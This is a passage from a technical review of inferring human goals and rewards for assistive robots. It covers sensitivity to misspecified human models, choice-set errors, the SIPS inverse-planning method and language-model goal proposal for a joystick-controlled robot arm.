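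To fit β, Ghosal and colleagues gave people known rewards to pursue and measured how well they did. In a study with seven people, using the fitted β improved what the system learned from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference when people only had to say which of two paths was better, since they were nearly always right. A fitted β also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with those who planned as if good outcomes were more likely than they are, so a single number can account for some systematic biases but not others.

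### A tiny error in the worst place

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model of the person is almost right. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

Their first result, which concerns continuous actions such as the exact angle of a joystick, is discouraging. For any record of behaviour and any assumed model, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so unlucky data does not explain the error.

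Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter θ describes the person's taste, from low numbers (θ near 0) to high ones (θ near 1). The person picks 1, so the assistant infers that θ is close to 1. But within a tiny interval around 1, people with θ near 0 are a billion times as likely to pick a number as the assistant's model predicts.

If that interval is a trillionth wide, fewer than one in a thousand of their choices fall in it, so the model describes them almost perfectly. But a choice that does fall there is hundreds of millions of times as likely if θ is near 0 as if it is near 1. The true θ is near 0, and the assistant's estimate is wrong by the full range.

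The proof puts such a quirk around every action in the record. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would occur in practice. It also would not work if the person had only a few buttons to choose from, because an action they took far more often than predicted would show up in the overall frequencies.

### When the error stays in proportion

Their second result needs two assumptions. Exactly one reward must explain the person's behaviour best. In addition, if one plots the logarithm of any action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downward everywhere by at least some amount $c$. This property, strong log-concavity, rules out sudden spikes like the quirk around 1. On average over possible records, the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ then satisfy

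$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D_{KL}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the truth and $D_{KL}$ is the average divergence between person and model in the situations the person actually encounters.

The theorem limits the squared error in proportion to the divergence, so a modeller has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself. An error within the limit can still do harm. In the opening example, the hidden bonus produces a divergence of only 0.031. If the possible gaps between A and B run from −1 to 1, $c$ is about 0.15, and the theorem limits the error to 0.64. The actual error is 0.5, which is within this limit but still reverses a gap of 0.2.

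Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the curve for "up" falls and then rises again as the reward increases.

Their experiments were reassuring, because a small divergence went with a small error in the reward in every case. In three small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer, safer spot worth 1. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, where the position of the landing pad had to be inferred, some pilots misjudged the engine's power and others were still learning to fly.

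Ten people then played a version of Lunar Lander with simple controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate their combined flights and treated it as the true human. Starting with a nearly optimal model of the pilot, the researchers mixed in more and more of the imitation, and the estimate of the landing pad's position became steadily more accurate.

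This is about the easiest test possible. Each experiment inferred a single number, which left little room for rival explanations. Revising the model of the pilot also only made it more accurate, whereas a researcher who adds one bias to a model may get another wrong. Still, the people's mistakes were real, and nobody had chosen them to suit the theory.

### A discount rate that is slightly off

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object to both of Hong and colleagues' assumptions because, in most real problems, many rewards explain the behaviour equally well, and because nobody has shown that log-concavity is typical.

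They also object to measuring error as the distance between parameters. Rewards of 1 for A and 0.99 for B are numerically almost the same as 0.99 for A and 1 for B, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. To compute their measure, a STARC distance, they remove the parts of each reward function that cannot affect the ranking, rescale the rest to a standard size and compare the results. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.5 for unrelated ones.

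By this measure, no model whose predictions change smoothly with the reward can guarantee a small reward error, however closely it matches the person. For example, an operator with the first of the two rewards above chooses A 50.25% of the time, and one with the second chooses it 49.75% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point in behaviour is enough to change the inferred reward from one to the other.

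In this example, however, the operator would hardly notice the mistake, because getting the wrong option lowers their reward by only 0.01. Under the STARC distance, it is still a complete reversal, because the distance measures losses relative to the difference between the best and worst outcomes, which is tiny here. If the assistant knew that the gap was at least 0.2 in one direction or the other, it would know that the operator chooses A either at least 55% of the time or at most 45%. A shift of less than five percentage points could then not reverse the ranking by itself. The hidden bonus reversed it in this example because it shifted the share by twelve points.

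The result about discounting is harder to dismiss. Most models assume that people value a reward less the later it comes, multiplying its value by a factor γ for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assistant's γ differs at all from the operator's, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be even roughly right. A year earlier, they had presumed that a nearly correct γ would give a nearly correct ranking.

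Their explanation uses two routes to the same place, one direct and one with a stop on the way. Suppose the direct route earns 1. The other earns nothing on the first step and 1 on the second. An operator with a γ of 0.9 values it at 0.9 and prefers the direct route by 0.1. The assistant assumes a γ of 0.95 and looks for rewards that reproduce this preference. Many do:

| Reward on first step | Reward on second step | Value if γ = 0.95 | Value if γ = 0.9 |
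|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.947 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 10.4 | −10 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Both rows fit the behaviour perfectly under the assistant's assumption. With the operator's own γ, the second row makes the indirect route look better than the direct one. If the assistant had used γ = 0.9 from the start, every reward that fits would have given the indirect route a value of 0.9, and it would not have mattered which of those rewards the assistant chose.

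The effect of the error also depends on how the assistant uses the inferred reward. If it plans with the same wrong γ in the same scene, it values the indirect route at 0.9 whichever row it has picked, so it takes the direct route, as the operator would. The error affects its choices when it uses the reward with a different γ or in a new scene.

The same holds for mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to actions. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor, when told to go right, moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 3 points for moving straight right and nothing for the diagonals. Another subtracts 3 points for moving straight right and gives 3 for either diagonal. Under both, the command "right" averages 1 point. On a firm floor, the command earns 3 points under the first function and loses 3 under the second. If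 the operator believes the floor is slippery and the assistant believes it is firm, the assistant can therefore infer the opposite of what the operator wants. Reddy's Lunar Lander players had a false belief of this kind about the speed of the game.

### Options the operator never had

An assistant can also be wrong about which options the operator was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its packaging catches the eye. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger bag infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

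They label each such error with a letter and a number in the table below. A means the person could choose the best option, and B means the robot wrongly assumes they could. The number shows whether the robot's list of options is too short (1), too long (2), or wrong in both directions (3). There is no B1, because the person could choose every option on a list that is too short.

Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava, using 24 random cases per class. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options.

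| Class | Best option open to the person? | Robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | too short | 0.04 |
| A2 | yes | too long | −0.04 |
| A3 | yes | wrong both ways | −0.001 |
| B2 | no | too long | 0.23 |
| B3 | no | wrong both ways | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so the typical error did not change what the robot did. B3's average comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. A1 and A2 have opposite results because the person picks the same option in both, and swapping the robot's list with the person's turns a loss into an equal gain.

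The severe failures occurred when the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot considered. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes an operator who is trying to carry coffee upright but cannot avoid spilling at least 75% of it. Suppose the operator's only alternative is to spill everything, each quarter of a cup counts for one point, and β is 1. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two goals, keeping the coffee in the cup and pouring it out. It then observes a 75% spill.

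| Spills the robot thinks possible | Belief that the operator wants to keep the coffee |
|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (correct) | 0.73 |
| only 75% (A1) | 0.50 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% (B2) | 0.12 |
| 0, 25, 50 or 75% (B3) | 0.05 |

With the full range of spills, the robot treats the operator's failure to do better as evidence that they cared less about avoiding spills. In the last row, it also ignores the one outcome the operator managed to avoid.

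Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of a long list, which makes B3 less likely, but Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a short one. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, with a perfectly rational operator, a list that is too long can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while a list that is too short can at worst teach it nothing. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, however, robots were more often underconfident when the list was too long.

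The shorter list seems better for assistive robots. The argument for a long list works when the operator could have shown the best movement, but a person with a two-axis joystick often cannot. A list that includes worse things the operator could easily have done protects the robot. Waiting for the operator to show them is impractical. If tilting the cup is 1 point better than turning it over and β is 5, the probability that an operator turns it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is only 29%.

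Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate the alternatives by altering each demonstration to make it noisier, use fewer inputs or change the input less often. Ten people then taught a seven-joint arm three tasks with a two-axis joystick. In one task, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. Standard Bayesian IRL learned to copy the flawed demonstrations. The new method came closer to the true reward, and participants rated it significantly higher.

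### What the theorems and the experiments assume

Hong and colleagues' experiments are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems. The theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every reward function in a very large set, so one bad pair breaks them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis and that a smaller set of rewards could avoid some of the problems. In the discounting example, the misleading reward needs +10.4 on one step and −10 on the next, which a system that assumes rewards are simple would not consider. Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one unknown number, and their simulated biases could not produce anything so strange.

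Inference can also go wrong when the rewards are not contrived. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with well-known biases, such as short-sightedness and an illusion of control, in small random problems with just 64 possible reward functions. Treating such a person as noisily rational could give worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the starting probabilities. Modelling the right type of bias helped, even when its assumed strength was somewhat off.

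They also found that biased people's goals can be easier to infer than rational people's, provided the model is correct. A perfectly rational driver might stay behind another car whether or not they like to go fast, because overtaking would gain them nothing in the end. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays behind if they don't, so a model that accounts for the short-sightedness can infer whether they like speed.

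An operator's choices alone are not enough to learn both their bias and their reward. An operator who often picks B could like B, or could like A and find B easier to reach. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier proofs by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, because some simple explanations are wrong.

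Recent work uses other evidence or weaker assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls reward inference "highly brittle" when the model is wrong. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a formula for how people act. This makes IRL similar to the labelled-data approach of the neural networks, and the training tasks have to resemble the later ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the person behaves the same way throughout, which rarely holds for someone using a joystick for the first time.

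*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) keeps a formula but adds limited attention to it, and compares the result with standard IRL on a simulated driver who may fail to notice things on the road. Standard IRL can explain driving over ice only by adding a bonus for ice to the reward. That reward might predict the driver's route well, but a car that acted on it would steer towards ice.

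### Choosing from a short list of goals

Most assistants in shared autonomy have an easier task than recovering a reward function. They only have to pick the right goal from a list in which each goal has a fixed reward function. If the operator gives many independent inputs, the assistant's belief settles on the goal whose predictions are closest in KL divergence to the operator's actual behavior. The right goal's predictions can be quite bad, as long as the predictions for the other goals are worse.

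In the two-goal joystick example, pushes to the left and right cancel each other out, so the assistant will eventually infer that an operator wants A if they push left more often than right. The model predicts 57% left and 8% right. An operator who pushes 30% left and 25% right behaves very differently from the model, but the assistant still infers the correct goal, after about ten times as many pushes on average.

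A hidden bonus of 0.5 for pushing right, which was enough to reverse the ranking in the opening example, barely matters here. The operator still pushes left 55% of the time and right 12%. The assistant would settle on B only if the bonus exceeded 2. If the two cups stand so close together that "left" has a value of 0.1 for A and "right" −0.1, a bonus above 0.2 is enough. A list of goals therefore offers protection only if the goals on it call for clearly different behaviour. This may be why Chan and colleagues got such poor results with only 64 rewards, many of which differed from one another in a single number.

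Sensitivity to discounting is also less of a concern. Skalse and Abate note that their negative result no longer applies if only a single step earns a reward, since γ then has no effect on which behaviour is best. The goal "grasp the blue cup" is close to this case. The assistant may still misjudge how strongly a push favours one cup over another.

These statements apply to the long run, but a reach for a cup takes seconds. When an operator steers around a vase, the resulting bias lasts for five or ten pushes, which may be all the evidence the assistant gets before it starts to help.

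Errors about which options were available also fully affect inference over a list of candidate goals. While the stick is in the mode for horizontal movement, the operator cannot raise the hand. If the assistant counts "up" as an available input, it will treat every horizontal push as evidence that the cup on the shelf is not the goal. This error is easy to avoid because the software tracks the active mode and can leave the other inputs out of the sum in the likelihood. However, it has no information about which inputs a particular person finds painful or impossible.

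The pessimistic results apply most strongly to goals that an assistant learns from demonstrations, as Zurek and colleagues' robot did. A neural network can represent a vast number of cost functions, the demonstrations reflect the operator's habits, and the robot is meant to use the learned cost function in new scenes. Before relying on what it has learned, an assistant could ask the operator to fetch a few named objects by hand. If the operator keeps drifting right on the way to a cup on the left, the drift cannot be a sign of what they want, and the assistant can correct for it in later demonstrations.

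## Inferring goals from plans that go wrong

A person can take a sensible-looking step toward a goal and find out too late that it has put the goal out of reach. Anyone who looks only a few steps ahead will tend to make mistakes like this, so they are not random. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce the model mismatch that such mistakes cause. Their method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), models how people plan as well as how they act.

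They developed it partly on a computer puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A player walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one example, the player picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores two more keys and opens the first door on the way to the blue gem. This uses up the player's only key and leaves the blue gem out of reach, but a human observer would still guess that the player wanted it.

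### Why random slips do not explain a wasted key

In a simplified version, the player has one key and stands at the first of two doors to the blue gem. The key could also open a side room with two more keys, which the player needs to get through both doors. The yellow gem lies in the open. The player opens the first door instead of walking away.

Suppose a noisily rational model gives each step a reward of −1, with β = 1. If the goal is yellow, opening the door wastes one step and has a probability of 0.27. If the goal is blue, opening the door makes the goal unreachable, which is equivalent to a reward of negative infinity, so the action has a probability of 0. The probability that the goal is blue therefore drops to 0 just when the player has given the clearest sign of wanting blue, and no later action can raise it. The noise is meant to stop a mistake from ruling out the player's true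 goal, but it only works for mistakes the player can undo.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which uses the noisily rational model. Bayesian IRL first computes a policy for each goal, meaning a probability for every action in every state, and then applies Bayes' rule to the observed actions. Their version values a gem at 1 and reduces that value by 10% for each step of delay, so a dead end is worth 0 rather than minus infinity. In the example with the wasted key, it gave the red gem the highest probability, and the probabilities stopped changing once the key was gone.

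Discounting also biases the inference toward nearby gems. A step forward is the best move whether the gem is 5 or 20 steps away. But if the only alternative is a step back and β is 5, the model gives the step forward a probability of 0.65 for the nearer gem and 0.53 for the farther one.

Another comparison method, plan recognition as planning, scores each goal by the extra length of the player's route, much like Dragan and Srinivasa's path formula. It assumes a route to every goal still exists. After the player wasted the key, it again gave all three gems equal probability, including the red one it had already ruled out.

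### A player who thinks a few steps ahead

In the model behind SIPS, the player has a goal and a partial plan. They follow the plan until it runs out or something unexpected happens, then plan again from where they are. To plan, they search through possible future states and stop after examining a random number of them, called the search budget. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran most tests with settings that give an average budget of 38 states. With those settings, about 12% of searches stop after ten or fewer states, and 3% go beyond 100.

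The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* always continues from the state $s$ with the lowest estimated total cost $f(s) = c(s) + h(s)$, where $c$ is the cost of getting there and $h$ is a rough estimate of the remaining distance. The noisy version picks the next state at random, with

$$P(s) \;\propto\; e^{-f(s)/\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the amount of noise, not a discount factor. At the usual setting of 0.1, the player is 22,000 times less likely to examine a state next if it looks one step worse. The noise therefore mostly breaks ties, and the plans differ mainly because of the budget. When the budget runs out, the player heads for the last state they examined.

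In the maze, $h$ ignores locked doors, so the search first explores the space behind the first door, which looks closer to the blue gem than the side room does. If it takes 30 states to find the route through the side room, nearly half of all searches stop too early, and many of the resulting plans start by opening the nearest door. Someone who wants the blue gem is then likely to waste the key, while someone who wants the yellow gem is unlikely to.

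### Following two particles

Adding up the probabilities of every plan a person might have made would take far too long, so SIPS uses a sample of guesses called particles, each containing one goal and one partial plan.

Suppose the door is three squares to the player's right. Particle 1 has the blue gem as its goal and the plan "right, right, open the door". Particle 2 has the yellow gem and the plan "right, up, up". Both start with the same weight.

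| The player… | Particle 1 (blue) | Particle 2 (yellow) |
|---|---|---|
| moves right | predicted this | predicted this |
| moves right again | predicted this | predicted "up" and loses almost all its weight |
| opens the door | predicted this | a copy of a better particle has replaced it |
| walks to the second door | plans again and predicts this | – |

After each move, SIPS multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observed state given the particle's prediction. It allows for measurement errors with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. Particle 2 is one square off in each of two directions, so its weight falls by a factor of $e^{16}$, or about nine million, relative to particle 1's.

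The belief in a goal is the total weight of the particles that have that goal. When too few particles carry most of the weight, SIPS draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy good guesses and drop bad ones. It can then refresh the set by proposing changes to individual particles, which can bring back a goal that the sample has lost. One kind of change gives a particle a new goal close to the player's current position, and the other makes it replan from about the point where its predictions went wrong. SIPS accepts each change with a probability that depends on how well the changed particle explains the moves so far.

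SIPS runs a new search for a particle only when that particle's plan runs out, as particle 1's did after the door. This saves most of the computing time, because SIPS never plans for parts of the maze the player doesn't visit.

### Accuracy and computing time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on Doors, Keys & Gems and three other tasks. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to a destination. In Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and in Intrusion Detection, an attacker pursues one of 20 combinations of attacks on computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, a quarter and three quarters of the way through each trajectory. The "oracle" version of Bayesian IRL was given the test trajectories in advance and computed its policies only for the states in them, which no real assistant could do.

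| Task | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53% → 67% | 33% → 92% | 42% → 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74% → 74% | 33% → 33% | 44% → 80% |
| Block Words | 78% → 91% | 42% → 56% | 73% → 96% |
| Intrusion Detection | 65% → 87% | 5% → 5% | 94% → 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL worked well only in Taxi, which has just 125 states. In the maze it needed almost an hour of preparation and still did no better than guessing, while SIPS started after 3.3 seconds and then took 0.7 seconds per move. This gap is too large to be explained by differences in the computers and programming languages used. But in Intrusion Detection, SIPS took over six minutes to start and 6.6 seconds per move, which would be too slow for many assistants.

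Plan recognition compares better with SIPS. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first at least as often as SIPS in all four tasks, though it needed up to 30 times as much computing time per move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that most of these tasks don't allow irreversible mistakes, and that ranking the right goal first is weak evidence that the probabilities are sensible. But SIPS also has a problem with its probabilities. Late in the non-optimal Intrusion Detection trajectories, the true goal's probability averaged 0.80, and its spread was about the largest possible for that average. SIPS must therefore have put the probability close to 1 in four fifths of the cases and close to 0 in the rest.

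The likely reason is that these tests used only ten particles per goal and left out refreshing, which is hard to tune and can slow SIPS down. Once all ten particles for a goal have made a wrong prediction, the goal is practically ruled out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state that inferring goals from failed plans generally requires refreshing, so the large accuracy tests left out a step that SIPS needs for its most distinctive ability. The evidence for that ability comes from a small set of examples. In a pilot study of ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, the correlation with people's average guesses was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the oracle version of Bayesian IRL. The study had eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

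### When the player plans differently

The non-optimal trajectories in those accuracy tests came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tried it on players who behave differently. These are the results three quarters of the way through:

| Player | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed planner | 73% | 87% |
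| A planner with an average budget of 8 states | 53% | 70% |
| Noisily rational | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

The result for real people in the maze is reassuring, since nobody knows their search budget or how they estimate distances. But the software saved a person's moves only after they reached the goal, so the data probably contain no failed plans. Some of the lower scores reflect behaviour that is hard to interpret under any model. When the simulated block stacker estimated progress very crudely, accuracy was 43%, and setting SIPS to assume the same crude estimate did not help (37%).

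### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the model to cover three kinds of mistakes. With some probability, the player temporarily confuses the goal with a similar one, such as the misspelling "paer" for "pear". The player's plan may also be short-sighted, as before. And with a small probability, the player carries out a different action from the one they planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

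Turning a tower that spells the misspelled word "paer" into "reap" takes four block moves, because each block can go straight onto the previous one. Turning it into "pear" takes six. The noisily rational model therefore gave "reap" a higher probability, while people concluded that the goal was "pear" as soon as the misspelled word was complete.

Alanqary and colleagues showed 16 maze trajectories to one group of people and block-stacking trajectories to another, and analysed guesses from 18 people in the first group and 27 in the second. In one maze example, people recognised which gem the player wanted as soon as the player wasted the key on the first door. The full model also inferred the goal at that point, but the probability that the noisily rational model gave that gem fell. Across all trajectories, the full model's inferences correlated with people's average guesses at 0.87 in the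 maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than for any version that left out one type of mistake.

The simpler models sometimes did slightly better than the richer model on a single type of mistake. The noisily rational model, for example, did well on short-sighted block stacking, probably because the player had to undo only one or two actions, which looks much like a slip. So the richer model matters most when a bad plan goes on for a while. Participants inferred the goals well even though they correctly described action mistakes only 20% of the time.

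These correlations measure how closely a model's guesses match people's guesses, not how often the model is correct. People are still a reasonable standard because they are good at this task. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.88 for GenEA, a newer model of block building, when people had to infer someone's goal or next action.

### More ways to be wrong

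Each addition to the model brings settings that somebody has to choose or fit. SIPS needs two numbers for the search budget, one for the search noise and a rule for estimating distance. The 2021 version adds two error rates and a description of which goals people confuse. That description can use letter swaps when the goals are words, but a kitchen assistant would need one of which cups its user tends to mix up. Other biases would need their own additions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, which models what a driver fails to notice, has so far recovered such biases only from simulated drivers.

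A model that allows for many planning mistakes may also miss a goal that isn't on its list. Suppose a player wants to leave the maze and walks past all three gems. Every particle has one of the gems as its goal, so SIPS can only attribute the route to bad planning. The average weight before rescaling could serve as a warning, because it drops sharply when no particle predicted a move. But it also drops when the right goal is on the list and none of that goal's ten particles contains the player's plan.

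Someone also has to write down the goals and a symbolic model of the world, which lists facts such as "door 1 is locked" and the conditions and effects of each action. Such a model suits puzzles better than a robot arm that moves continuously. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding motion planners for such cases.

### Adding what the person says

A person's actions are often consistent with several goals, and a short instruction can clarify which one they have. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* models the person as planning for both partners and saying part of the plan aloud. If the person asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, the assistant works out which one would fit a sensible joint plan for each goal. A language model estimates how likely the wording is for each possible request, and Bayes' rule combines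 this with the likelihood of the person's actions.

| Evidence | Probability of the true goal, gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and instruction | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

People averaged 0.67 on the gem puzzles, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images and text, scored 0.29. In some problems the person had not acted before speaking, which partly explains the low scores for actions alone.

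As in Javdani and colleagues' system, only the person's own behaviour counts as evidence. If the assistant's behaviour counted too, an assistant that had been standing still could treat its own inaction as part of the person's plan and infer a goal that requires no help.

This system replaced the short-sighted planner, returning to a noisily rational model with an uncertain β. When its assistance was tested, a simulated person followed the joint plan, so nobody wasted a key. The method also checks every goal in turn, which becomes impractical when there are many.

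### Language models as parts of the calculation

More recent systems use language models to generate what researchers used to write by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a puzzle's rules and pictures and had it write the symbolic world model and the possible goals. An extended version of SIPS then did the inference.

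The system's advantage appears when the rules change. In one maze, the player walks up and turns right toward a blue key. If keys work only once, people think the player wants gem B, because closer keys would have been enough to reach the other gems. If keys are reusable, people think gem A is equally likely. The system made the same adjustment. With reusable keys, its correlation with people's judgements was 0.75, compared with 0.52 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, although o3 did about as well as the system on most other versions of the puzzle. When Gemini judged the goals itself from the same symbolic model, the correlation fell to 0.45. The system still needs a grid it can read square by square and a description that lists the possible actions.

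Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, also apply Bayes' rule with ordinary arithmetic, but they get the likelihoods from a language model. In their test, someone walks past a Chinese restaurant to check on a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to eat Chinese food. The right conclusion is that they like Japanese food best. With GPT-4o, the combined method gave this conclusion a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when the same model answered directly. Two other prompting methods increased confidence that the person preferred Chinese food, which confuses the outcome of a failed plan with its goal.

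Some language models can weigh evidence without this help. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026), models had to infer which of about 20 block arrangements someone was building. GPT-4o's top choices included the true goal in 41% of cases when it saw every action, no better than when it saw a tenth of them. Seeing every action instead of a tenth raised GPT-5.4's score from 53% to 77%, and that of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 63% to 99%. The early scores of these two models overstate their accuracy, because they often named six or more goals as equally likely. A conventional method that checks off the necessary steps toward each goal reached 100%.

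Language models can stand in for the planner on a real robot too. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, had a language model predict what a person would do under each of four candidate goals and compare these predictions with what the person did. In a pilot with five people building a block structure with a robot arm, this reduced the average number of steps from 6.4 to 5.2. Mangalindan and colleagues leave calibrated probabilities to future work.

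Inverse planning at every step is slow, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, use it mainly during training. Their network looks at someone's behaviour and proposes several goals $m$ with probabilities $q$. It needs no labels, because the reward comes from a planner or language model that estimates how well each goal explains the actions:

$$R \;=\; \sum_m q(m)\,\log\big[P(\text{actions} \mid m)\,P(m)\big] \;-\; \sum_m q(m)\log q(m)$$

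For a given set of goals, this reward is highest when $q$ follows Bayes' rule. If the product in square brackets is 0.08 for one goal and 0.02 for the other, $q$ should assign them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After training, the network computes these probabilities in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues report that it is more accurate and faster than methods that do the inverse planning each time. The network also learns the assumptions of whatever computed the reward, so if that was a planner that never wastes a key, the network will misinterpret the actions of people who sometimes waste one.

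### Measuring how far people look ahead

Most of these later systems replace SIPS's short-sighted planner with a noisily rational planner or a language model. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, return to limited planning and use people's behaviour to estimate how far ahead they plan. They train several policies that share one reward function but sum its rewards over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 in a street-crossing game. A second network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

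On held-out episodes, this method predicted the next action of 52 street-crossing players with 64.7% accuracy, against 54.9% for standard IRL. For 47 people in a driving game, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 71.8%. The improvement alone does not prove that people's foresight varies in this way, because a mixture of several policies can fit behaviour better whatever the policies represent. The estimated planning depth did correlate with how anxious or impulsive people said they were, which suggests that it captures something real about them. However, more accurate predictions of people's actions do not guarantee a better estimate of their goals.

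## A robot arm whose possible goals are proposed by a language model

Most assistants need somebody to list the possible goals before the operator starts, but in a kitchen such a list soon goes out of date. Once the operator has opened the oven, for example, "put food in the oven" should replace "open the oven" on the list. Fu and colleagues have a language model update the list while the operator steers. Each proposed goal is a particle, like the guesses in SIPS, and the system uses the joystick input to choose among them. It keeps several goals under consideration, whereas the Vision-Intention Model of Jia and colleagues generates a single description of the operator's goal.

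### Proposing goals until they repeat

Object-detection software turns the camera image into a text list of objects with their positions and orientations. The language model, GPT-OSS-120B, receives this list along with the goals the operator has already completed or rejected. The same request runs many times in parallel, and each run returns an action and an object, such as "open" and "oven". A language model then groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "open the oven" and "pull the oven door open" count as one goal.

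To decide when it has enough proposals, the system goes through them one by one and estimates their coverage, the probability that the next proposal would fall into an existing group. It uses the Good–Turing estimator, which statisticians developed for questions like how many animal species a survey has missed:

$$\hat C \;=\; 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. Many one-off goals suggest that others are still missing. The system stops collecting proposals when the estimate reaches 0.95, then drops the goals that came up only once.

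Suppose the first proposal is "push the microwave" and no later one repeats it. Coverage then cannot reach 0.95 before the twentieth proposal, when it is 1 − 1/20. The number of times each remaining goal came up sets its starting probability:

| Goal | Proposals | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| open the oven | 9 | 0.47 |
| pick up the sponge | 6 | 0.32 |
| pour the coffee | 4 | 0.21 |
| push the microwave | 1 | dropped |

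The rule can also end the proposals much too early. If the first two agree, $f_1$ is 0 and the estimated coverage is 100%. Fu and colleagues mention no minimum number of proposals, and without one the system would continue with that single goal.

Even 20 proposals give only a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee for this estimator. With 95% confidence, its error is at most

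$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{n}}$$

For 20 proposals, the limit on the error is 1.18, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot be wrong by more than 1. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would take more than 10,000 proposals. The formula covers the worst case, so the error will usually be smaller, but "95% coverage" is not a precise measurement here.

### Matching the joystick to the proposals

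For each goal, the system works out how it would move the arm next, and compares this movement with the operator's input, averaged over one second. The likelihood depends on the angle $\theta_g$ between the two:

$$P(\text{input} \mid g) \;\propto\; e^{\beta \cos\theta_g}$$

The system then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, as Jain and Argall's filter does. The expected movement can be more complex than a straight line. For "open the oven", the arm lines up with the door and then pulls it. When the system doesn't know how to carry out a goal, it assumes a straight line to the object. It then expects the same input for picking up the sponge as for pushing it aside, so it can't tell the two goals apart from the joystick input.

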